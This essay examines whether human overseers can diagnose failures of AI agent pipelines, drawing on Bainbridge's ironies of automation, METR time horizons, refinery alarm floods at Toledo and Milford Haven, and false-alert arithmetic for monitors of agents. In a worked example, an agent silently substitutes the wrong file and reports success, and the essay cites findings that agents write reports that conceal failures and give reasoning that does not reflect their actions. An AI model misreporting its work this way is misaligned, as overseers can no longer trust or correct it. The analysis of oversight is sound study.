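# Can Human Overseers Still Diagnose Failures in Highly Automated AI Pipelines?

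## What a human overseer of an automated system has to do

In supervisory control, a machine carries out a task while a person watches, adjusts its targets and steps in when something goes wrong. Chemical plants, power grids and airliners have worked this way for decades. Companies now run some of their office and software work this way too, with an employee overseeing AI agents. The overseer has to notice, explain and repair the failures of a system that mostly runs without them. Researchers who study control rooms have long doubted that people can still explain failures once the machine does nearly all of the work, and the same doubt now applies to AI agents.

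In a chemical plant, an automatic controller might keep a tank half full by opening or closing the inlet valve in response to a level sensor. The operator watches this control loop and many others on control-room screens, and makes few adjustments on an ordinary shift. When an alarm sounds, the operator can change the target level, work the valve by hand or shut the unit down.

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or a database. An agent pipeline is one or more agents, with their tools and checks, arranged so that each step uses the output of the one before. Suppose a retailer uses a pipeline every Monday to decide which customers get a discount. One agent fetches the customer data, another works out who has stopped buying, and a third writes the emails and sends them. A small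 program checks that the data file has the right columns before the second agent uses it. A marketing manager receives a summary and is responsible for the result.

The manager can inspect this pipeline through approval prompts and traces. At an approval prompt, the agent's software pauses until a person allows or refuses the next action, such as sending the emails. Users who see many prompts tend to stop looking at what they approve, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses as "approval fatigue". A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. Traces are long and dense, and agents produce them faster than anyone reads them. Some companies drop most of the prompts. *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, a guide to ways of working with coding agents, describes an orchestrator, a program that turns a backlog of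 tasks into continuous work for agents. The person steps in only when something fails, which the guide calls "management by exception".

### Detection, diagnosis and recovery

An overseer who steps in has three jobs. Detection is noticing that something is wrong. Diagnosis is finding out what is wrong and why. Recovery is returning the system to a state that people can trust.

Suppose that one Monday the retailer's first agent opens last year's customer list instead of the current one. Both lists have the same columns, so the check passes. The emails go out and the agent reports success.

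On Wednesday a woman who closed her account in the spring writes to ask why she has a discount. The manager has now detected a failure but doesn't know its cause. The database may be out of date, the calculation may be wrong, or the third agent may have mixed up the addresses. To find out, the manager has to know which step feeds which and read back through the trace to the call that opened the file. The trace shows that a colleague moved the current list on Friday. The agent got an error when it first tried to open the list, so it searched the folder and took the file with the most similar name.

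The manager has to know why the numbers were wrong. A manager who knew only that they were wrong would probably have rerun the job, and the agent would have picked the same file. Recovery here means restoring the list, rerunning the job, and then finding whatever else used the bad output, such as the discounts already promised and a stock forecast that reads the same table.

An approval prompt would have helped little, because the manager expected the agent to read a customer file. The agent's summary was misleading. Mitchell and colleagues note that AI agents are known to write reports that conceal failures and to give written reasoning that does not reflect what drove their actions.

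### Bainbridge's ironies

Much of the later writing on this subject draws on *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which takes most of its examples from process plants and a few from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge defines an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect.

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" describes an engineer who thinks operators are unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The engineer still leaves the operator every task that was too hard to automate, often with little thought about how a person will do it. The operator usually has to monitor the automatic system and, if it isn't working properly, take over or call someone more experienced. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault.

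People cannot monitor an automated system closely for long. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from around 1950, which showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes. Plants therefore rely on alarms, but someone then has to notice when the alarms stop working. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge's more serious objection is that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task." No person can verify the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the plant installed it to decide faster than a person and take more variables into account. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and it is unclear by what standard, if the plant bought the computer because human judgement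 was not good enough.

Automation can also hide a fault. If the tank springs a slow leak, the controller opens the inlet valve a little further and the level stays where it was. The screen shows a normal level until the valve is fully open and the level drops. Bainbridge says that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way, and she wants automatic systems to fail obviously. The retailer's agent hid a fault in much the same way when it found a substitute for a missing file without reporting the problem.

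People are slower to recall long-term knowledge they rarely use, a loss that later writers call skill decay. Bainbridge adds that people develop knowledge of a process only by applying it and getting feedback on whether it worked, so classroom teaching without practice has little lasting effect. She reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

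Operators who stop controlling a process by hand also lose their knowledge of its current state, and they lose it immediately. A person who controls a plant by hand remembers the results of earlier predictions and decisions, which are more useful than raw readings and take time to build up. Bainbridge calls this knowledge "working storage" and notes that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has just been called in by an alarm hasn't had time to do this, and has to act on minimal information or spend time that the process may not allow. Working storage is a forerunner of what researchers now call situation awareness, which means perceiving the state of a system, understanding it and projecting what comes next.

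Put as a paradox, automation gives the operator a task that only someone in continuous control of the process could do.

The paper reports no experiment, and some of the studies it cites found benefits from automation. In one, people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots flying on autopilot reported more planning during aircraft emergencies, apparently because the autopilot left them free to think. Bainbridge also grants that frequent alarms keep a plant's operators in practice. The problems she describes should therefore be worst where automation is most reliable, and she concludes that the most successful systems may need the most spending on operator training.

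### How long agents work unattended

If Bainbridge is right, it matters a good deal how much of the work agents now do alone. The usual measure is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to one half.

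Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the time horizon on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, then jumped. She puts it at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model on METR's tasks in January 2026, and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were still improving fast and getting harder to measure. METR had by then added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse where the work called for judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue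 on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

A horizon of 12 hours measures how hard a task is. METR rejects reading it as the time an agent spends working by itself, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% in the definition matters more to an overseer. An agent fails about half the time on tasks at its horizon, and when that horizon is 12 hours, each such failure leaves the trace of a job that would have taken a skilled person more than one working day.

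The trend is solid, but the number of hours is less certain. Cotra herself does not take the 12 hours literally, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a plausible systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's tasks are also self-contained and can be scored by a program, and the horizons are much shorter for messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on work inside their own companies, and found that the extrapolations at 80% success were 33 and 41 times too long.

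In actual use, coding agents mostly work for short stretches between stops. Anthropic found in early 2026 that the median turn in Claude Code, its coding agent, lasted around 45 seconds. The growth was in the longest runs, which went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. Experienced users tend to stop reviewing each action and interrupt only when they see a need, according to the same summary. These figures are most of a year old and count one session at a time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes researchers who use coding agents all day, often in several sessions at once, and agents that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Someone running four agents at once is not watching any given one most of the time, even if its turns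 are short.

### The argument in five premises

Mitchell and colleagues carry Bainbridge's reasoning over to AI agents, and so does Friedrichsen, in *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog post that goes through her paper point by point. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. Unfamiliar failures need diagnosis. No ready-made response fits them, so someone has to find out what happened, and why, before repairing it.
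2. Diagnosis needs a mental model, meaning a working idea of how the system's parts affect one another, and current knowledge of the system's state.
3. Automation erodes both, and a failure then delivers information in a volume that nobody can read in time.
4. Deployments of AI agents resemble control rooms in these respects.
5. Nothing else fills the gap, whether better displays, training or a second machine that does the diagnosing.

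If all five premises hold, companies are relying on overseers to explain the failures that overseers are least equipped to explain. But the argument depends on every one of the premises, and they are open to quite different objections.

Bainbridge allows an exception to the need for diagnosis: she recommends that the machine shut itself down when doing so is simple and cheap. Much of what agents do is easier to undo than a chemical reaction. For example, a programmer can discard a bad change to a file without learning why the agent made it. Discarding the change is not enough if the agent has also done something irreversible, like sending the retailer's emails, or if the same fault returns on the next run.

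Bainbridge thought that overseers need knowledge of their own even when they have good written procedures, because procedures could never cover every case. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. She left open how much knowledge is enough.

The premise about erosion combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is about what a person has lost, through disuse or not following the process, by the time a failure occurs. The second is about the failure itself, which in a plant can set off an alarm flood, with alarms arriving faster than one operator can deal with them. Even an expert operator with recent practice might be overwhelmed by the alarms, while one who is out of practice might cope if they were few and clear.

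The comparison between agents and control rooms may be the weakest part of the argument. Friedrichsen concedes that the loss of skill is not yet visible among people who oversee agents, since they took up the tools only months ago and still do much of the work themselves. Time pressure also differs, because a reactor keeps changing while its operator thinks, whereas a manager can reread a finished trace. Bainbridge ends her paper by remarking that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. She also wants computers to make decisions by methods and at a speed the operator can follow, so that someone who doubts a decision can retrace the steps. Agent traces seem to meet this demand only in part. They give the steps in ordinary English, but a running agent produces them faster than anyone can read, and the stated reasons may not be the real ones.

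Bainbridge's question about alarms also applies to a second machine that diagnoses the first, because somebody has to notice when the second machine is wrong. This problem is less serious because a diagnosis is often easier to check than to produce. If the retailer's manager had been told which file the agent had opened, they could have confirmed it in a minute.

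## When alarms arrive faster than operators can read them

Process plants are the easiest place to check whether a failure can overwhelm its overseer with information, because their control systems log every alarm. An alarm is a signal, usually a sound and a flashing line on a screen, that something is wrong and the operator needs to act. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, wants every alarm to have a defined response and to come early enough for the operator to carry it out. An alert is less urgent. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) gives the example of a vessel reaching its target temperature, which an operator may want to know about but need not act on at once.

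By convention, an alarm flood starts when more than 10 alarms reach one operator in 10 minutes. It ends when the rate drops below five in 10 minutes, according to the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021).

A single broken part can set off many alarms. *Alarm Management By the Numbers* (VanCamp, 2016) gives the example of a pump that shuts down unexpectedly and triggers three alarms, for pump failure, low outlet flow and low discharge pressure. If the pump feeds a tank, the tank's level drops and triggers a fourth alarm, and whatever the tank supplies runs short and triggers more. The automatic controls' response to the disturbance can trigger further alarms. A reading that hovers around its limit can also trigger the same alarm many times a minute, which engineers call chattering.

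Stanton, Harrison and colleagues point out in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* that plant designers make this worse by attaching alarms to individual measurements and setting the limits for normal running. An operator should expect low flow and low pressure in a unit that has shut down, but the alarms sound anyway. Most alarms in a flood may therefore be accurate, but they are triggered by consequences of the fault, and the operator has to work back to the fault itself.

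### Where the figure of ten comes from

Plants take their alarm targets from three documents. EEMUA 191 is a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, which was founded by companies that own industrial sites. It first appeared in 1999 and reached its fourth edition in December 2024, according to PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024). ISA-18.2 is the American standard, which the International Society of Automation (ISA) issued in 2009 and updated in 2016. ISA also helped turn it into an international standard, IEC 62682. All three set much the same targets. Those listed below come from earlier editions, and "upset" means a disturbance that takes the plant out of normal running.

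| Measure | EEMUA 191 | ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per 10 minutes in steady running | Under 1 is very likely acceptable, 1 to 2 is manageable, over 5 is probably too demanding | About 1, with 2 as the most an operator can manage |
| Alarms in 10 minutes after an upset | Under 10 should be manageable, 20 to 100 is hard to cope with, over 100 will very likely make the operator abandon the alarm system | No more than 10 |
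| Time above the limit | Under 1% of the time during upsets | Under 1% of all time, measured over at least 30 days |
| Mix of priorities | 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | The same |

The figure of 10 seems to have come from experience, with the research following later. VanCamp, who works for a control-system vendor and votes on the ISA-18.2 committee, writes that the targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees and need more research to support them.

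Some of that research already existed. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) describes an earlier analysis of video recordings of operators handling upsets in simulator training. The researchers timed each kind of action and estimated that an operator needs about 49 seconds per alarm on average. Other work on mental workload suggested that people should be busy for no more than 80% of the available time. Dividing 49 seconds by 0.8 gives 61 seconds, or about one alarm a minute. The estimate supports the target, but it depends on the displays operators had at the time, and the researchers were checking a number that had already been published.

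The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of plant operators and automation vendors, paid Louisiana State University to test the figure directly. In *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (Uhack, 2010), 39 volunteers worked through ten short scenarios on a pipeline simulator. The volunteers were students, according to *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, a Chemical Processing article by two people involved in the research. They responded equally fast at one, two, five and ten alarms per 10 minutes, and significantly more slowly at 20.

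Working operators did much better in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011), which tested 25 pipeline and refinery operators in hour-long runs at 15, 20, 25 and 30 alarms per 10 minutes. Their response time changed significantly only between 25 and 30 alarms. They took 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. Thirty alarms in 10 minutes leave only 20 seconds for each, so a queue began to form at that rate. The operators kept time for the important alarms by spending less on the low-priority ones.

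So the limit of 10 looks conservative for an experienced operator. But the operators in these runs had little else to do, and the experimenters measured how quickly and accurately they dealt with individual alarms, which is a different job from tracing fifty alarms to one fault. When the professionals repeated part of the students' test, the two groups did about equally well at 10 alarms in 10 minutes, but at 20 the professionals were about twice as fast. Neither study tested operators who had lost practice, but if skill makes that much difference, they might reach their limit sooner, and nobody watching them on a quiet shift would notice.

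Few plants stay within the limit. Reising and Montgomery collected one to three months of data from each of 37 operator consoles, mostly in North America. Every console had at least one 10-minute period with 10 or more alarms, and 24 had at least one with more than 100. Industry as a whole was probably worse, because companies tended to send data from their better consoles.

### The Toledo refinery fire

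A fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey, on 20 September 2022. *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), the report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, gives the fullest account of what the control room faced. The day before the fire, the operators' console averaged about nine alarms an hour. On the day of the fire, it recorded 3,712 in the 12 hours from 6:50 a.m., an average of about 52 every 10 minutes.

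That morning, a leak and the emergency shutdown of one unit disrupted the tower that distils crude oil. In the evening, a drum connected to that tower began to overfill with naphtha, a flammable liquid. At 5:41 pm an operator opened a valve to send some of it to the refinery's coker gas plant. The naphtha overfilled a tower there and ran through a bypass line into the fuel gas mix drum, which supplies gas to the refinery's furnaces and boilers and should not contain liquid.

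The high-level alarm on the mix drum sounded at 6:10. The control room radioed the workers outside at 6:17, just after a second alarm for an even higher level. The workers drained naphtha from the pressurised system onto the ground, and at 6:46 the vapour caught fire.

During that night shift, the console received between 24 and 281 alarms every 10 minutes. In the roughly eight minutes from 6:10 through 6:17, it received 55. An operator who started with a clear screen and handled one alarm a minute would have finished eight and had 47 waiting. Clearing those would have taken another 47 minutes even if no more had arrived, but the fire started 29 minutes after that period. At 19 seconds per alarm, the fastest average in the Louisiana experiment, the operator would have finished 25 and had 30 waiting.

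This calculation is rough because operators do not handle alarms strictly in order and can dismiss a repeat at a glance, and because more than one person was working a console that night that normally has one. But seven minutes passed before anyone radioed, even though the screen marked the mix drum's alarm as high priority. One operator told investigators that he had felt "very overwhelmed" while the alarms were "still just pouring in."

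The seven minutes were a delay in acting on a known kind of alarm. The operators also had the harder task of finding where the liquid was coming from, and they did not find the source in time. The valve to the coker gas plant stayed open until 7:04, nearly 20 minutes after the fire started.

Between 5:30 and 6:45, the console received 765 alarms from 203 sources. The most frequent alarm, for high flow from the coker gas plant to the mix drum, was also the operators' best clue. At 6:30 it sounded 22 times in one minute. The CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it, and suggests that the operators may have been too overwhelmed to work out why it kept sounding.

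It is hard to say how much of this the alarm flood explains. Naphtha had taken the same route into the same drum in 2019, but the company had not effectively told its control-room operators. Operators often qualified with little or no experience of handling upsets, and the crude unit had no simulator to practise on. An operator who knew about the 2019 incident might have recognised the high-flow alarm at once, even among hundreds of others. CSB concludes that the alarm flood contributed to the accident, along with weak protection against overflow and poor learning from earlier incidents.

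The console met the ISA-18.2 targets in most months of 2022, so the usual statistics gave little warning. The targets allow floods for up to one per cent of a month, or about 7.2 hours, so a plant can pass even if one operator has a seven-hour flood in a single shift. CSB asked ISA to add targets for individual floods, such as their length and peak rate, and ISA told CSB that it intends to do so, according to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025).

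### Better alarm lists

Most plants show alarms in a list with the newest at the top. When many alarms arrive at once, the list moves while the operator is reading it, and older alarms scroll off the screen. The operator then can't see which of them have cleared, or which belong to the same piece of equipment.

*Addressing alarm flood situations in the process industries through alarm summary display* (Laberge, Bullemer and colleagues, 2014) compared the ordinary alarm list with two alternatives. Both alternatives added an overview that grouped alarms by equipment area. One stacked each area's alarms vertically in a panel, and the other arranged alarms from left to right in time. The same four researchers describe the trial in Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays*. Forty-five console operators from a Sasol synthetic-fuels complex in South Africa each had two hours of training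 and then faced six simulated floods. The floods averaged 110 alarms per 10 minutes, of which about 30 were distinct. Operators had to identify where the problem was, which alarms mattered most and what underlying condition they indicated, so the task was closer to diagnosis than those in the Louisiana experiments.

How operators used the display mattered a great deal. Trainers had taught them to pick the area that needed attention, narrow the list to that area's alarms and look for a pattern before acknowledging them together. Operators who did this identified more of the underlying problems, and the benefit was greater with the time-based overview than with the ordinary list. This evidence is partly correlational, since operators chose whether to follow the advice and better operators may have been more likely to follow it.

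Many operators went back to their old habits and used every display as one long list. Some thought they were doing better that way because they noticed fewer alarms and didn't know what they had missed. Their training had included no feedback on their performance. An overseer who judges a monitoring tool by how manageable the work feels could make the same mistake.

In a later three-month pilot, all the operators at one console and half of those at another chose the time-based display for their normal work. Sasol adopted the display as a product on Honeywell's control system. One of the four researchers worked for Honeywell at the time of the trial.

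Grouping alarms by priority has had mixed results. Students at Louisiana State performed about 40% better at the highest alarm rate with a grouped list, according to Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates*. Buddaraju found no significant difference among working operators, although their average times were better with grouping and most of them preferred it. The two experiments are not quite comparable, because a third of the students' alarms were high priority, against 5% of the operators', which left far fewer urgent alarms for grouping to highlight in the operators' experiment.

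### Fewer alarms

Alarm rationalisation means reviewing every alarm and keeping only those that require a defined response. Engineers can also adjust the remaining alarms. A deadband keeps an alarm active until the reading is well clear of the limit, which prevents the alarm from repeatedly switching on and off. A delay prevents brief departures from the normal range from triggering an alarm. Suppression hides alarms that are meaningless in the plant's current state, such as a low-flow alarm for a unit that has shut down.

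These methods can greatly reduce the number of alarms, because a few sources usually produce most of them. VanCamp describes a common pattern in which ten sources out of many thousands account for about 80% of all alarms. The CSB thinks deadbands and delays would have made the alarm flood at Toledo more manageable, and that the operators could then have stopped the naphtha.

There is less evidence that operators diagnose faults faster with fewer alarms. *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (Chemical Processing, 2021) describes an experiment for the Center for Operator Performance in which 11 operators from a Canadian ethylene plant handled a refrigeration compressor failure on a realistic simulator. Each operator worked through four scenarios, with either about 250 alarms or about five, and with or without software that carried out most of the shutdown. In every scenario,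 a valve stuck open while the display showed it closed. The operators knew that a valve would fail and had to find out which one.

Participants reported a much lower workload with five alarms than with 250, but the plant flared (burned off) about as much excess gas. The researchers measured flaring from the first alarm until the operator found the stuck valve, so a quicker diagnosis should have reduced it. Removing 98% of the alarms apparently didn't help participants find the valve much faster, although 11 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The shutdown software cut the operator's work from about 120 control moves to about eight and reduced both workload and flaring, so in this case automating more of the task helped the person overseeing it.

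Older studies were also discouraging. Stanton and colleagues review one from 1989 in which software removed 80% of the alarms. With the software, operators took more control actions and needed longer to bring the plant under control. The experimenters suggested that the operators might have been diagnosing more thoroughly. Stanton and colleagues think the operators lacked information, because alarms that look redundant help operators keep track of the process. Without those alarms, operators have to search for the information themselves.

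In their own experiment, Stanton and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the number of irrelevant alarms from the effect of how fast alarms arrive. Forty-five people, none of them control-room staff, watched a scrolling list and sorted each message as one of four target alarms or as irrelevant. Between 2% and 10% of the messages were targets, and a new message came every one, four or eight seconds. People detected targets less well when messages came every second than at the slower rates, but the proportion of targets made no significant difference. On this evidence, irrelevant alarms do harm mainly by using up time. However, each group had only five people. Even the slowest rate amounted to 75 messages per 10 minutes, which would be a severe flood in a plant. The task also required people only to sort messages, which is much faster than acting on them.

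Removing alarms also has risks. The Energy Institute warns that an alarm which seems to duplicate another may have become part of an operator's mental model. For example, when it sounds early, it may prompt the operator to check for other symptoms of a particular problem. A reviewer who judges each alarm separately would miss this. A review that focuses on the most frequent alarms may also neglect the most important ones, which should rarely sound.

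At Toledo an operator shelved, or temporarily hid, the two high-level alarms on the coker gas plant's tower while it was filling with naphtha. The tower then overflowed towards the mix drum. Shelving the alarms had removed an essential part of the explanation from the screen, though it is a sensible way to reduce noise from alarms an operator already knows about. The high-flow alarm, which sounded 22 times in a minute, could easily have been hidden too. A rule that suppressed it as a nuisance would have removed that clue, whereas a deadband or a delay might have reduced the 22 soundings to one or two. An operator who sees no alarm also can't immediately tell whether the plant is healthy or the alarm system is broken. This happened before the 2003 North American blackout, when a utility's alarms stopped sounding.

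### Why most alerts about rare failures are false

Most of the alarms at Toledo were responses to real disturbances, and the problem was their number. A program that watches AI agents for harmful behaviour can send far fewer alerts and still waste most of its overseer's time if nearly all of them are false.

Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs in a month and 10 of them do something harmful. A monitor catches 95% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, which sounds like a good monitor. It flags 9.5 of the harmful runs on average. It also flags 1% of the other 9,990, or about 100. The share of alerts that are real is

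(0.95 × 10) / (0.95 × 10 + 0.01 × 9,990) = 9.5 / 109.4,

or just under 9%. The overseer gets about 109 alerts, and fewer than 10 of them are real.

Catching every harmful run would hardly change this, since it would add only half a real alert. Reducing false alarms matters much more. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless runs instead of 1%, about half its alerts would be real. Bainbridge expected operators' difficulties to be worst where automation is most reliable, and here that follows from the arithmetic alone. If the agents improved until only one run in 10,000 was harmful, the original monitor would raise more than 100 false alerts for each real one.

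The number of false alerts also depends on what the monitor examines. Suppose it judges each tool call separately, with a 1% chance of wrongly flagging any one of them, and a run contains 50 calls. If the errors are independent, a harmless run has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of triggering at least one false alert, and the monitor would flag nearly 4,000 harmless runs a month. Real errors tend to cluster in particular kinds of run, which would lower that figure, but longer runs would raise it.

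When most alerts are false, people respond differently to the next one. Stanton and colleagues cite Hale and Glendon's proposal that people who have experienced false alarms start by assuming the next one is false too, and become more distrustful with each further false alarm. They also cite Sorkin's report that people regularly disable warning systems in locomotives, aircraft and process plants. The Energy Institute similarly expects operators to be slower to attend to an alarm they have recently seen misfire. These are mostly observations and expert judgements, and a company cannot use them to work out how many false alerts its staff will tolerate.

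Participants in the scrolling-list experiment by Stanton and colleagues coped with a range of real-alert shares that includes the invented case's figure of just under 9%. But they could recognise a target by reading a line of text in front of them, whereas a true alert about an agent may look the same as a false one until someone has read the trace. They also had to classify every message, so distrust had little chance to affect them.

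Some neglect may even be reasonable. If about one alert in 11.5 is real, checking is worthwhile only when missing a harmful run would be more than 11.5 times as bad as the effort of a check. Deleting a customer database would easily be that bad, so the overseer should check every alert when the agent could have done so. But checking 109 alerts a month at 15 minutes each takes about 27 hours, and someone who has found nothing in the last ten will be tempted to skim the eleventh, much as users stop reading approval prompts when there are many of them.

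A company could put a second check between the monitor and the overseer. If it kept 95% of the real alerts and only 10% of the false ones, the overseer would get about 19 alerts a month, and nearly half would be real. The two checks together would miss about one harmful run in ten, compared with one in twenty for the monitor alone. These figures assume the second check is as accurate on the runs the monitor flags as on any others. If it has the same weaknesses as the monitor, it may pass on the same false alerts, leaving the overseer with more than 19 alerts a month.

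## How operators work back from symptoms to a cause

An operator who believes an alarm still has to trace the symptom to its cause. Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's nuclear research establishment at Risø, did much of the early work on how people do this. He and his colleague Jensen recorded electronics technicians thinking aloud as they looked for faults in equipment, and published their analysis in 1974. In *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator*, Rasmussen (1976) discusses 40 of those recordings alongside others from power station start-ups.

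Rasmussen turned to technicians because the recordings of plant operators revealed so little. The operators mostly announced the plant's state and what they were doing, and rarely read out a number or explained how they had reached a conclusion. They gave more detail only when something unfamiliar happened, which was too rare to study. The technicians' job was easier in some ways, because faulty equipment on a workbench doesn't usually get worse while the technician thinks.

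### Matching, tracing and testing

Rasmussen's later work, as Venkatasubramanian and Rengaswamy (2003) summarise it, distinguishes topographic search, which compares the system with a template of normal operation, from symptomatic search, which starts from the symptoms. In a symptomatic search, an operator may recognise a known fault at a glance, or think of a possible fault and check whether it fits. These need such different knowledge that it makes sense to separate them, giving three methods: matching symptoms to a known fault, tracing the fault by topographic search, and testing a possible fault.

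An operator who matches symptoms remembers what earlier faults looked like. A stopped motor with low flow and low pressure downstream means that a pump has shut down, and the operator can respond in seconds. This requires a memory of typical plant states, which Rasmussen compares to snapshots, but not an understanding of why a stopped pump produces those readings. The operator has no snapshot of an unfamiliar fault. They may recognise nothing, which at least makes the difficulty obvious, or mistake the fault for a familiar one that shares most of its symptoms. Stanton (1994), describing a model by the engineer William Rouse, notes that rules about symptoms suit familiar situations and that unfamiliar ones may call for a topographic search.

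Tracing means following the system part by part and comparing each reading with its normal value. If the flow into a heat exchanger is normal and the flow out is not, the fault is probably in the exchanger or one of the meters. The technicians usually worked this way, taking readings in quick succession, judging each one separately, and following a mental map of how signals typically flow through electronic circuits. They needed the map and the normal values, but only a basic understanding of the particular device.

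Tracing can find a fault that nobody has seen before, because a part that receives good input and gives bad output is suspect whatever has gone wrong inside it. It can also be quick. In a chain of 64 stages with one fault, someone who starts in the middle and rules out half the remaining stages each time needs six checks, while someone who starts at one end may need 63. In a chemical plant, though, material and heat loop back from later stages to earlier ones, and automatic controllers adjust working equipment to make up for a faulty part, so bad readings can appear on both sides of the fault. Tracing also requires normal values to compare readings with, and an operator may have none when half the plant has shut down.

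In testing, the operator guesses that a particular part has failed, works out what else would then be true, and checks whether it is. This requires what Rasmussen calls a functional model, which includes the rules that connect one reading to another. Testing handles loops, false readings and simultaneous faults better than tracing does. But it is slow, and it can only find faults that the operator thinks of, which is a serious weakness when the fault is unfamiliar.

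Rasmussen's technicians reasoned carefully in this way when taking readings was unpleasant or risky. In the ordinary workshop they kept to their search routines, even when thinking about the readings they already had would have been quicker. He describes this as a pronounced fixation on familiar routines. He thinks most plant operators can reason carefully, and that the usual problem is whether they will do so under real working conditions.

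The argument about automation depends on the premise that operators need a mental model to diagnose faults. On this evidence, that model can sometimes be quite simple. The manager of the retailer's discount pipeline could trace the fault by comparing each step's output with its output on an ordinary Monday. The manager would need to know which agent feeds which and what a normal customer list looks like, but not how a language model works. A manager who had never looked at the list on an ordinary Monday would lack even this basic knowledge.

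The depth of a diagnosis also depends on its purpose. Rasmussen (1991), in *Diagnostic reasoning in action*, distinguishes diagnoses that aim to explain a failure, compensate for it, repair it or punish someone for it. An operator who wants to keep a tank from overflowing can stop searching once they know where the liquid is coming from, but a mechanic repairing the jammed valve has to find out why it jammed.

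### The shut valve at Milford Haven

On the morning of Sunday 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Lightning started a fire on the crude oil distillation unit, which staff shut down. By the end of the morning they had also shut down every unit of the neighbouring cracking plant except the fluid catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. About five hours after the disruption began, an explosion wrecked part of the site. It injured 26 people but killed nobody, partly because few people were there on a Sunday.

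According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the direct cause was that pumps were sending liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, while the control system showed the valve as open. The vessel was the debutaniser, a column that separates butane and lighter gases from petrol. Once it was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system, into the line to the flare where the refinery burned off waste gas.

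A drum on that line was meant to catch any liquid. Marsh (2020), in *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture*, explains that the refinery had modified the drum years earlier. Its pumps originally moved liquid quickly to storage, but after the change they returned it slowly to the process to save hydrocarbons. The drum overfilled, and liquid entered an outlet pipe designed for gas and weakened by corrosion. The pipe broke at an elbow and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which ignited 110 metres away.

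Each method of diagnosis would have had a different chance of finding the shut valve. High column pressure and gas going to the flare are common in a big upset, so matching these symptoms to a cause would probably have led operators to the storm and the equipment it had stopped. An operator tracing the liquid through the column would have reached the outlet valve, but would have moved on to the next part because the valve's reading, the only false one, showed it as open.

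Testing could have exposed the valve, if someone had compared the flow into the column with the flow out. Whatever enters a vessel and doesn't leave must still be inside:

rate at which liquid builds up = flow in − flow out

Suppose 90 tonnes an hour were entering the column and a meter downstream showed nothing leaving. The column would be gaining 1.5 tonnes a minute, whatever the screen showed about the valve. Comparing inflow with outflow doesn't use the valve's position signal, so an error in that signal cannot hide the problem, and the operator doesn't have to suspect the valve beforehand.

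No screen at Milford Haven showed this balance. HSE found that the control-room graphics lacked the necessary overviews of the process, so operators would have had to collect the flows and do the subtraction themselves. In its full investigation report of 1997, HSE counted 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.3 seconds. Investigators could not count the alarms for the whole upset because the system had overwritten other alarm records.

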